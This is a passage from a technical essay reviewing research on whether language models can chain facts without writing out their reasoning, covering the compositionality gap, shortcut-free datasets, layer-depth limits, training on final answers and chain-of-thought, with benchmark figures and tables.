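Other experiments found almost no improvement with size. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) compares GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters. After fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) on single-hop questions, the models answered 93–94% of them correctly, but only 1% of two-hop and three-hop questions at every size. The paper attributes the failure to what the pretraining data contained. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, cite evidence that increasing model size improves performance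 on the first hop but hardly on the second.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares models trained from scratch under controlled conditions. In one test, a model had to follow a link in the prompt and then retrieve a birth year. Random guessing would score 33.3%. When the prompt contained no other text, every configuration stayed within five percentage points of that score except transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. These scored about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The improvement came late, but its steepness is unknown because only the largest transformers had started to improve.

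### Excluding shortcuts

The compositionality gap can shrink without a model getting better at combining facts. A web page about a film may also mention the director's birth year, so a model can learn to associate the title with the year without identifying the director. It might also answer that an actor comes from the United States because the name sounds English. Larger models presumably memorise more of these associations, which would shrink the gap even if they combined facts no better than smaller models.

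Shortcuts learned from names that occur together could affect Khandelwal and Pavlick's results. Mount Rainier National Park and Washington, D.C., for example, surely appear together in many texts. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the researchers detected no trace of the director in its internal activity before the answer appeared, even when the answer was right. This doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, since a trace could be present in a form that their method misses.

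One remedy is to remove questions that allow shortcuts. The SOCRATES dataset, from late 2024, excludes questions that a model could guess or whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. For example, a model may have seen Scarlett Johansson and the United States together many times, which could help it answer a question that starts with one and ends with the other. The best models combined about 80% of the facts they knew when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops, so depth can't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues cite these results as a reason to measure composition separately from knowledge of the facts.

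Another remedy is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on statements about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The data contained 693 pairs of linked facts. For 450 pairs, the models also saw the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written reasoning, so that they could learn how to combine facts. The test used the two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs, which were left out of the training data.

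The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning, but all four performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. The compositionality gap was therefore close to 100% in GPT-4o and in the two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

But the models could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model got over 99% of the first hops right, about 65% of the second hops and roughly 20% of the combined questions. Multiplying the accuracies of the two hops predicts about 64%, so j must be about 31% to match the result.

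The contrast shows that latent two-hop reasoning is possible, because no text before the fine-tuning could have linked the fictional person to the language's creator. It also suggests that tests using only invented facts can underestimate models' ability. Models may store facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning differently from facts learned throughout pretraining. Balesni and colleagues accept this possibility but note that it wouldn't explain why a new fact combines with an old one but not with another new one. They also found that models did better than chance when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

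### From two hops to four

A dataset from January 2026 is designed to exclude shortcuts by linking real facts from largely unrelated subjects. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A three-hop question might use an element's atomic number to pick a year, ask who won a Nobel Prize that year, and then ask for the winner's day of birth. The model must give only the answer.

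Always giving the most common answer to any one type of question would score less than 5%, for both final and intermediate answers. The dataset also avoids descriptions that work almost like names. For example, "the 17th US president" is so closely tied to Andrew Johnson that a model may identify him without a separate retrieval. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so the questions are answerable and a strong model can recall most of the facts in them.

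GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it replies. Without it, both models did worse:

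| Model | Two hops | Two-hop accuracy squared | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 3% | 5% |
| Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 21% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 36% | 34% |

The middle column is the product formula's prediction. If the models know nearly all the facts, most failures must happen when they join one fact to the next. A two-hop question has one join and a three-hop question has two, so three-hop accuracy should be the square of two-hop accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, 0.60² gives 36%, and the actual result was 34%; the prediction without filler is also close. The formula is less accurate for GPT-4 and for Opus 4 without filler, but those three-hop scores are so low that lucky guesses could explain much of them.

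Counting hops rather than joins fits the scores worse. A 60% score on two hops would imply a 77% success rate per hop, and therefore about 46% (0.77³) on three hops, well above the 34% that Gemini 3 Pro scored.

Four-hop questions don't fit the pattern, though. They have three joins, so Gemini 3 Pro should answer 0.60³, or 22%, of them correctly, but it did no better than the other models. The last join may be much harder than the earlier ones, or the network may run out of layers for the computation. The four-hop questions might also use more difficult combinations of facts, since the dataset contains only a limited number of question types.

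The percentages also depend on which facts the questions use. On two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its private reasoning, so the test supplied the start of its answer and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. The dataset's creator estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the results.

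#### Longer chains in open models

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) provide a second check, with chains of up to six hops. They built the chains from Wikidata, an online database of facts, using 30 relations such as director, founder and birth year. To limit shortcuts, they removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. They tested each model with reasoning switched off, and only on chains whose separate facts it had answered correctly.

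When open models had to rely on memory in October 2026, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions. Their compositionality gap, the failure rate on these questions, was therefore still 36–63%. Their accuracy was at most 12% on four-hop questions and 2–6% on six-hop questions. For a model that scores 64% on two hops, the formula predicts 26% on four, more than twice what any of the models achieved.

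The researchers also supplied the facts in the prompt, with an invented name for every entity and 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. Every model then answered all the two-hop questions correctly. The Kimi model scored 99% on three hops, 81% on four, 58% on five and 29% on six. If each join between hops had the same success rate, 99% on three hops would imply about 97.5% on six. Instead, accuracy fell by a larger proportion with each added hop, to 82% of its previous level at the fourth, 72% at the fifth and 50% at the sixth.

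This looks more like a limit on how many steps a network can perform in one go, as Wei and colleagues suggested, than an independent risk of error at each step. The model combines facts almost perfectly below the limit, but its accuracy falls quickly beyond it.

The number of hops alone doesn't determine where models reach their limit. Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a prompt listing the connections in a random network of 50–60 points. Models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9–40%. Yet they had handled two-hop Wikidata chains in the prompt without trouble. The random network is harder partly because the model has to rule out points with a shorter route to the starting point.

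#### Adding facts instead of chaining them

A companion to the January dataset contains questions that ask for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Either fact can be retrieved without the other. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.0% of these questions correctly using filler, and Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% correctly when the prompt repeated the question five times.

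A harder version asks for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum. This adds a retrieval that can't start until the addition is complete. Accuracy fell to 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.3% for Opus 4.5. The two versions aren't exactly matched, because the harder one leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts, but the drop is still one of the clearest signs that a dependent step lowers accuracy more than an extra fact does.

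Models were also better at adding several facts than at following a chain with the same number of hops, although the difference was smaller than the dataset's creator had expected. With six facts to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, even though the median total was 288. Small errors matter more in a chain of retrievals, because a model that gets an atomic number wrong by one will name a different element.

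Yu and colleagues call the number of facts in a question its depth, which mixes these two cases. Ranking four events by date requires four facts, but no date depends on another. Even so, the Qwen3-8B model failed 93% of their four-fact ranking questions and 38% of the questions about stepping forward in time. Each figure comes from only 13 or 14 questions, but the results are enough to show that independent facts can still be hard to combine.

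### Later models

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had far surpassed these results on some tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports scores on 37 benchmarks that models had to answer without a chain-of-thought. On a task that requires a series of lookups, Astra got all 1,000 questions right, including those with ten hops, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%.

Astra's median improvement over GPT-5.5 across all 37 benchmarks was 12 percentage points. It improved by 37 points on the lookup task, 56 on causal reasoning, and 40 on a test of keeping track of what different characters believe, but by only 8 on multiple-choice school exam questions. This pattern would be expected if Astra had become especially good at performing steps in sequence. But GPT-5.5 had already scored 81% on the exam questions, which left less room for improvement. The two models also had different instructions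 and sampling settings.

The lookup task belongs to a group of abstract reasoning tests, so the ten-hop result probably says more about chaining than about recalling facts. An informal test with 24 hand-written prompts, most of them chains of real facts, gives some idea of Astra's abilities there. Several of its questions ask which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the person whose name a certain city's airport bears. The questions differ only in how they identify the city:

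| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a step to the start of the question. Astra's accuracy falls unevenly as the chain grows. It drops most when the added step is Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact. Each percentage comes from asking a single question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how consistently the model answers that question and may not apply to other questions of the same depth.

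The informal results suggest that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. This may be partly because Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once and can therefore perform more steps before answering. If so, scale alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### Are the curves for longer chains steeper?

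The comparisons between GPT-4, Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Astra cannot provide a transition width. The developers have not published the models' sizes, so performance cannot be plotted against size. Release dates are a poor substitute for size, since Opus 4.5 came out after Opus 4 but did worse on the January dataset.

One test of steepness doesn't require the model sizes, because each model attempted both two-hop and three-hop questions. If three-hop accuracy is always the square of two-hop accuracy, its logarithm is twice that of two-hop accuracy, and the two curves stay the same distance apart on the double-log plot. If the extra hop made the curve steeper than squaring predicts, that distance would shrink as models improved.

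The logarithm of three-hop accuracy is 2.3 times that of two-hop accuracy for Opus 4 with filler, and 2.1 times for Gemini 3 Pro with filler. Both ratios are close to two, and the small decrease from 2.3 to 2.1 could easily be chance. The ratio for GPT-4 is 1.4, but lucky guesses would have a large effect on such low scores. The results therefore fit simple multiplication reasonably well between two hops and three, and show no clear sign of further sharpening.

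The four-hop results are more compatible with a rise steeper than multiplication allows. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on four hops is 5% or less, the logarithm of that accuracy is at least 5.9 times the logarithm of its two-hop accuracy, whereas multiplication predicts three times. If a later model answered 90% of two-hop questions and 73% of four-hop ones, the ratio would fall to three, and four-hop accuracy would have risen more steeply than multiplication allows. Astra's results make this plausible, but they come from different questions, and a change of architecture could produce the same pattern.

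Training methods can also change the gap as much as scale does. Yu and colleagues compared three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each of which gave consistent answers on 88–90% of single-fact checks. On questions that required two facts, the models failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. The failure rate varied with the type of post-training, although each figure comes from at most 25 questions. A chart of these and much larger models could show a sharp rise, a gradual one or none, depending on which of the three it included.

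A better test would give the same two-, three- and four-hop questions to a single family of models closely spaced in size, using only facts that even the smallest model knows. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 results come closest to this for two-hop questions, and they show the gap closing gradually. They don't cover chains of more than two hops, so they can't show whether the gap closes more steeply for longer chains.

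## Why a model that knows the steps may fail to learn the chain

Because models can fail two-hop questions even when they know both facts, the product formula needs a factor j for the chance that a model joins them. The formula doesn't explain why j would be low or why it would rise with scale. It may be low because the network runs out of layers before the last step, or because training on final answers alone gives the model too little guidance. The model may also have learned the facts in a form it can use at the start of a chain but not later.

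### Finding the first answer too late

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing out any steps, the transformer has to identify John Lennon early enough for a later layer to retrieve Yoko Ono.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they swapped in a different song and measured whether the hidden state pointed less strongly to the name Stevie Wonder. It did up to 71% of the time in the smallest model, compared with 50% by chance, and the figure rose with model size. For the second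 hop, they artificially strengthened the name in the hidden state and checked whether the model's answer became more like the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. This happened about 60% of the time, and model size made little difference.

The flat result for the second hop could explain why two-hop accuracy lags behind knowledge of the facts. But accuracy could still have improved, because that result measures how often an answer moved in the right direction, not how often it was right. On the SOCRATES questions, which exclude shortcuts, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports that larger models did slightly better in every family.

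Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layer at which each entity appears. They copied a hidden state into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. In six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, this revealed the intermediate entity in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually appeared later. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed despite knowing both facts. But in two of the six models, the intermediate entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

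The researchers then copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the network continue, so that it ran some of its layers twice. For 32–66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. These percentages are an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice, because a 32-layer model offers 496 such pairs of layers, and some may work by luck.

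Larger models have more layers, but they don't seem to finish the first hop any earlier relative to their depth. In Llama 3 70B, the intermediate entity appeared at layer 27.1 of 80 when the model succeeded, or 34% of the way through the network, compared with 28% in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that earlier research similarly found no systematic difference between model sizes in how much of their depth they use, and no evidence that later layers combine intermediate results. But those studies averaged over every token of an answer, which could hide a combining step that happens at only one token.

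In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) read hidden states in the same way on questions with up to four hops that the models had answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the usual order held for two-hop questions, with the intermediate entity appearing at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. The researchers propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from late in the chain, and that later layers select among them. If so, a network doesn't need a separate group of layers for each hop. But a shortcut would also produce an early answer, so these results may mainly show how models avoid following a chain.

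### How many layers a chain requires

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove how many layers a chain needs. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions on n items if

H(d + 1)p < n log n

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the hidden state and p is the number of bits used for each number. With the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model (12 heads and a length of 768) and 16 bits, one layer is too few once there are more than about 11,000 items.

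*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to more layers, but for a harder task in which the functions also take a second input. The functions in its proof are so large that, for a two-layer network with the same dimensions, writing out just one would take more than 10⁵⁰⁰ tokens. The proof shows that more steps can require more layers, but it doesn't give a threshold for any real model.

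A model needs few layers to follow a chain when the prompt contains all the facts. Suppose a prompt lists the links A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. One layer can find the next item for every starting point. The second can join neighbouring links, so that A leads to C and C leads to E, and the third can take A to E. Each additional layer doubles the distance covered. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a construction for a task of this kind that follows k links with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is 4 layers for four links and 11 for a thousand. Under a standard conjecture about parallel computing, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k unless the network is very wide.

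This method relies on every fact having its own place in the prompt. When the facts are in the model's parameters, there are no such places for the intermediate entities. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, studied this case with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Because the relations come before the name, the network has to carry a summary of the whole series of relations forward to the end of the question. The number of possible summaries can grow exponentially with the number of hops k, while each layer can pass on only a limited number of bits. From this they derive a minimum number of layers:

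L ≥ k/(8pdH)

With the GPT-2 dimensions above, this amounts to one layer for every 1.2 million hops. The proof also assumes that the network's attention doesn't depend on which person the question names.

Their experiments are more informative. The researchers trained small transformers with two to five layers on enough data for a 12-layer model to learn each task. The table gives accuracy on new questions.

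| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The models need about one more layer for each extra hop to reach 95%. In a 12-layer model that had learned four-hop questions, the researchers also replaced hidden states to see which layers the answer depended on. Information about the first intermediate entity mattered most in the first layer, and information about later entities mattered in successively later layers. These models learned from invented facts with fixed wording, which may explain why the order is clearer in them than in the pretrained models.

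A network can also make up for missing layers with width. According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a network that stores facts about N entities and R relations can answer k-hop questions without writing out the steps if the dimension of its entity vectors grows as R^k log N, or if it has a hidden layer of about N·R units. With 20 relations, R^k is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four.

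### When only the final answer earns credit

A network may have enough layers for a task and still fail to learn it. The standard example is sparse parity. The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. In the sparse version, only a few bits count, and the network has to learn which ones. If three bits out of 32 count, a network that has found two of them still does no better than guessing, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

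Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained a two-layer network on five tasks of this type, each with its own three bits. For each task, the strength of the network's skill stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly. They explain the shape with a simplified model in which the strength R is the product of two parameters, one for each layer. Training changes each parameter in proportion to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small, and growth in one speeds up growth in the other. The strength therefore increases at the rate

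dR/dT = rR(1 − R/S)

where T is training time, S is the full strength and r is a learning speed proportional to how often the task appears. Starting from a strength of R₀, the solution is

R/S = 1/(1 + (S/R₀ − 1)e^(−rT))

Going from 10% to 90% of full strength always takes 4.39/r. The length of the plateau before the rise depends on the starting strength:

| Starting strength (R₀/S) | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 90% | Ratio |
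|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4/r | 6.8/r | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 | 7.0/r | 11.4/r | 1.6 |
| 0.000001 | 11.6/r | 16.0/r | 1.4 |

A weaker start makes the rise later and, on a logarithmic axis, steeper. A rarer task has a smaller r, which multiplies both times by the same factor and so only delays the rise. In one experiment, the fifth task was about 13 times rarer than the first. Nam and colleagues fitted a single constant to the first task and could then predict when performance on the other four would rise, so a long plateau doesn't necessarily make the rise unpredictable.

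All five tasks had three relevant bits, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as the number of parts increases. Sparse parity also isn't a deep task, since a shallow network can compute it. It is hard to learn because the network has to find a combination of bits that is useful only when complete.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows that chains can have the same problem. In its task, a network follows an item through k reorderings of N items given in the input, alternating with k hidden reorderings that it has to learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution. But if training includes only full chains, a broad class of learning methods, often used as a stand-in for gradient descent, needs a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with k. In principle, about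 kN log N examples contain enough information to find the solution. Learning is hard because a partly correct solution gives answers no closer to the right ones than a wrong solution does, so the training signal doesn't favour it.

Training is no longer exponentially hard when the data includes shorter chains. A standard transformer learned the four-step task when the researchers trained it on 100,000 examples of one-, two- and four-step chains, but not when they trained it only on four-step chains.

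#### Multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a similar failure in a more familiar task. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers and write only the answer, starting with the units digit. It got less than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. Yet two layers are enough. Another two-layer model, trained with the working written out and then gradually removed, reached 100% while writing only the answer.

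The model trained on answers alone quickly learned the first two digits it wrote and the last one, and then the third. It never learned the four in the middle. The units digit depends on a single product of two digits, but a middle digit depends on up to four such products and on a carry that depends on all the earlier columns. To give the model more guidance, Bai and colleagues also trained it to predict the running sum at each digit, which is the total of the products in that column plus the incoming carry. With this added target, it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing written steps.

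But putting spaces between the digits had a large effect, so weak guidance on intermediate values isn't the only obstacle. A larger model may also help. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%.

Teaching the parts separately doesn't always help. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter model on a task that requires following a trail of matching words, along with four simpler tasks that covered all the necessary operations. The model learned the simpler tasks but needed about a million examples of the full task, roughly ten times as many as the simpler tasks required together. A 28-million-parameter model learned the full task from 300,000 examples when the researchers also trained its middle layers to predict intermediate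 results. The larger model, without this extra training, scored zero with the same amount of data.

#### Data requirements for longer chains

Yao and colleagues measured how much data a model needs to learn chains of facts without written steps. They invented 500 people linked by 20 relations and trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on every single fact, plus a sample of multi-hop questions. With 20,000 two-hop questions, it answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. Longer chains took far more:

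| Training questions | Three-hop accuracy | Four-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Not tested | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | Not tested | 100% |

Each extra hop therefore multiplied the data requirement by about ten. To find out why, the researchers kept the questions at four hops but allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops. The model could then learn the task from 20,000 questions instead of 2 million. The amount of data the model needs seems to depend on the number of possible combinations of relations rather than the number of facts in the chain.

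Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, reduced the number of four-hop questions the model needed to 100,000. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. Wang and colleagues found that a mixture was enough for their task, so the benefit of a strict order may depend on the task or the training method.

### Facts learned in the wrong position

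Longer training does not always enable a model to use a fact it knows in a chain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on a large set of invented facts, each presented on its own, and on two-hop questions that used only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had appeared in two-hop training, even if it had seen the first fact only on its own. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training.

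A model that learns a fact on its own stores it in the lower layers, but a two-hop question needs the second fact in the upper ones. By layer 5, the network has usually found the intermediate entity in a two-hop question. In a one-hop question, it has already found the answer by then, so the upper layers only have to convert that answer into output. The researchers checked this by using a linear formula to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5, which worked almost perfectly for one-hop questions but much less well for two-hop ones. The success of putting hidden states back into earlier layers in pretrained models fits this account.

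One remedy is to run the same layers twice. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, the model learned to answer all types of two-hop question, including those whose second fact had never appeared in a chain. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a looped design of this general kind.

Venuto and Venuto got the same result without changing the network. In their data, 95% of the facts appeared in two-hop examples and 5% appeared only in isolation. They added a second copy of every fact, with a meaningless token that moved it into the position of a second hop. Accuracy on two-hop questions about the isolated 5% then rose from near zero to 100%. This worked only if the other 95% of facts also appeared in the new format and training still included two-hop examples. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the model learned to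 combine only part of them.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes a similar experiment in ordinary English, with 100,000 invented people who each had a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the pretraining text included two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend. After fine-tuning on three quarters of that group, a small GPT-2 model answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about the rest of the group. For people whose facts appeared only one at a time, it answered no more than 2%, regardless of which of nine kinds of extra pretraining text the researchers added. Three-hop accuracy never exceeded 2% for either group.

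The 76% accuracy may partly reflect memorization. The pretraining text contained two-hop statements about the people in the test, and according to the paper, the model probably learned associations specific to them, not a general way to combine facts. Accuracy also depended heavily on how those statements were worded. Statements that left out the friend's name raised accuracy to 54% on their own, while those that included it left accuracy at 2%.

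The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. The importance of the second position could explain this. When a question combined an invented fact with a real one, the real fact came second, and the models had presumably seen it in many contexts during pretraining, including chains, whereas they had seen an invented second fact only by itself.

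### Effects on the steepness of the curve

A shortage of layers could make accuracy on deeper tasks rise more steeply with model size, as well as later. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so it grows roughly with the cube of the number of layers if width increases in proportion. Suppose a k-hop chain starts to work at k layers and works fully at k + 1. Accuracy then completes its rise as parameters increase by a factor of ((k + 1)/k)³, which is about 3.4 for two hops, 2.0 for four and 1.4 for eight.

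The experiments give this idea limited support. Detkov and colleagues found that accuracy falls increasingly fast beyond three hops, which does look like the effect of too few layers. But in Yao and colleagues' experiment, one extra layer raised two-hop accuracy from 31% to 96%, while raising four-hop accuracy from 38% to 95% took two. Larger pretrained models also seem to spread the first hop over more layers, which would leave fewer layers for extra hops than the simple calculation assumes.

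There is better evidence that training on final answers alone causes steep rises. In the data table above, three-hop and four-hop accuracy each went from under 7% to over 94% when the number of questions doubled, so the transition width is below 2. In the formula for sparse parity, anything that weakens the starting signal narrows the rise on a logarithmic axis, and an extra step could well weaken that signal. The amounts of data in the table are too far apart to show whether the four-hop rise is narrower than the three-hop one. The number of combinations may also predict the rise better than depth does, since restricting the relations removed the extra data requirement even though the questions still had four hops.

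These steep rises might not appear on a plot against model size unless the amount of training data also increases. On a smaller version of the four-hop task, with 40,000 training questions, accuracy was 9% for the smallest GPT-2 model, 10% for the medium one and 11% for the large one, which has about six times as many parameters as the smallest. With 80,000 questions, all three scored over 96%.

Missing exposure blocks a chain at any model size, so accuracy stays flat as models grow. Exposure could still affect how steeply accuracy rises when developers add new text. Suppose a share x of the facts a model knows has appeared in a position that makes them usable later in a chain. A k-hop question needs k − 1 such facts, so accuracy could be at most about x^(k−1) if exposure is independent from one fact to the next. This is the product formula again, with exposure in place of step success rates.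 Whether accuracy rises more steeply for longer chains depends on how x grows with the amount of text.

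## How chain-of-thought changes the curve

A transformer runs once for every token it writes, and each run can read all the tokens before it. Once a model has written the name of a film's director, finding that person's birth year is no harder than answering a single-hop question. Chain-of-thought replaces one deep computation with a series of shallow ones, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps.

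Errors can still accumulate, because a wrong name stays in the text and leads to the wrong year. The model also has to write the right steps. The product formula for a written chain therefore needs another factor:

A = w · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

Here w is the chance that the model sets out a suitable series of steps, and each q is the success rate on one step. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model setting out the wrong steps, the kind of failure that lowers w. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters correctly multiplied 4 by 6 to get 24, but it had left out the conversion from feet to inches. The 540-billion-parameter version converted the length to 48 inches first and got 8.

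Failures of this kind seem to be common. Of 45 problems the 62-billion-parameter model got wrong, the researchers blamed misunderstanding for 20 and a missing step for 18. Correcting the arithmetic with a calculator raised the larger model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

The same study tested whether written steps help only because they give the model more time to compute. LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems directly and 14.3% with written steps. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as filler instead of the steps, and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. Apparently, it needed the intermediate results before the answer. Newer models may differ, since filler helped Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro on multi-hop questions.

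### Earlier rises and new jumps

Each prompt in these experiments contained eight solved problems, with or without the working, followed by a new problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step word problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Size | MultiArith, direct | MultiArith, written steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written steps |
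|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 0.42 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 2 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 8.7 | 32.4 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 7.6 | 44.9 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 7.3 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 42.2 | 94.7 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

On MultiArith, written steps made PaLM's curve look less abrupt and LaMDA's more abrupt. PaLM's direct accuracy stayed low up to 62 billion parameters and then rose to 42%. With written steps, most of the rise came earlier, between 8 and 62 billion. LaMDA's direct accuracy never reached 9%, but with written steps, its accuracy rose from 2.4% at 8 billion parameters to 32.4% at 68 billion.

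Small models did worse with written steps than without them. They often wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, or repeated themselves and never gave an answer. Stanford HAI puts the crossover on grade-school problems at about 10²² FLOPs of training compute. Below that amount, w is so low that the step success rates hardly matter.

PaLM's results also allow a rough test of the product formula. On SingleOp, a set of one-step word problems, its direct accuracy was 41.8% at 8 billion parameters and 87.9% at 62 billion. If a MultiArith problem is like two SingleOp problems in a row, squaring these figures should give MultiArith accuracy with written steps. The squares are 17% and 77%, and the actual scores were 16% and 74%. On the double-log plot, the slope between these sizes is 0.93 for SingleOp and 0.88 for MultiArith with written steps, but only 0.09 for MultiArith without them. Once the model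 wrote out its steps, the longer task had about the same curve as the single step, but shifted to larger model sizes. Two model sizes are weak evidence, and at 540 billion parameters both scores are too near the ceiling to compare.

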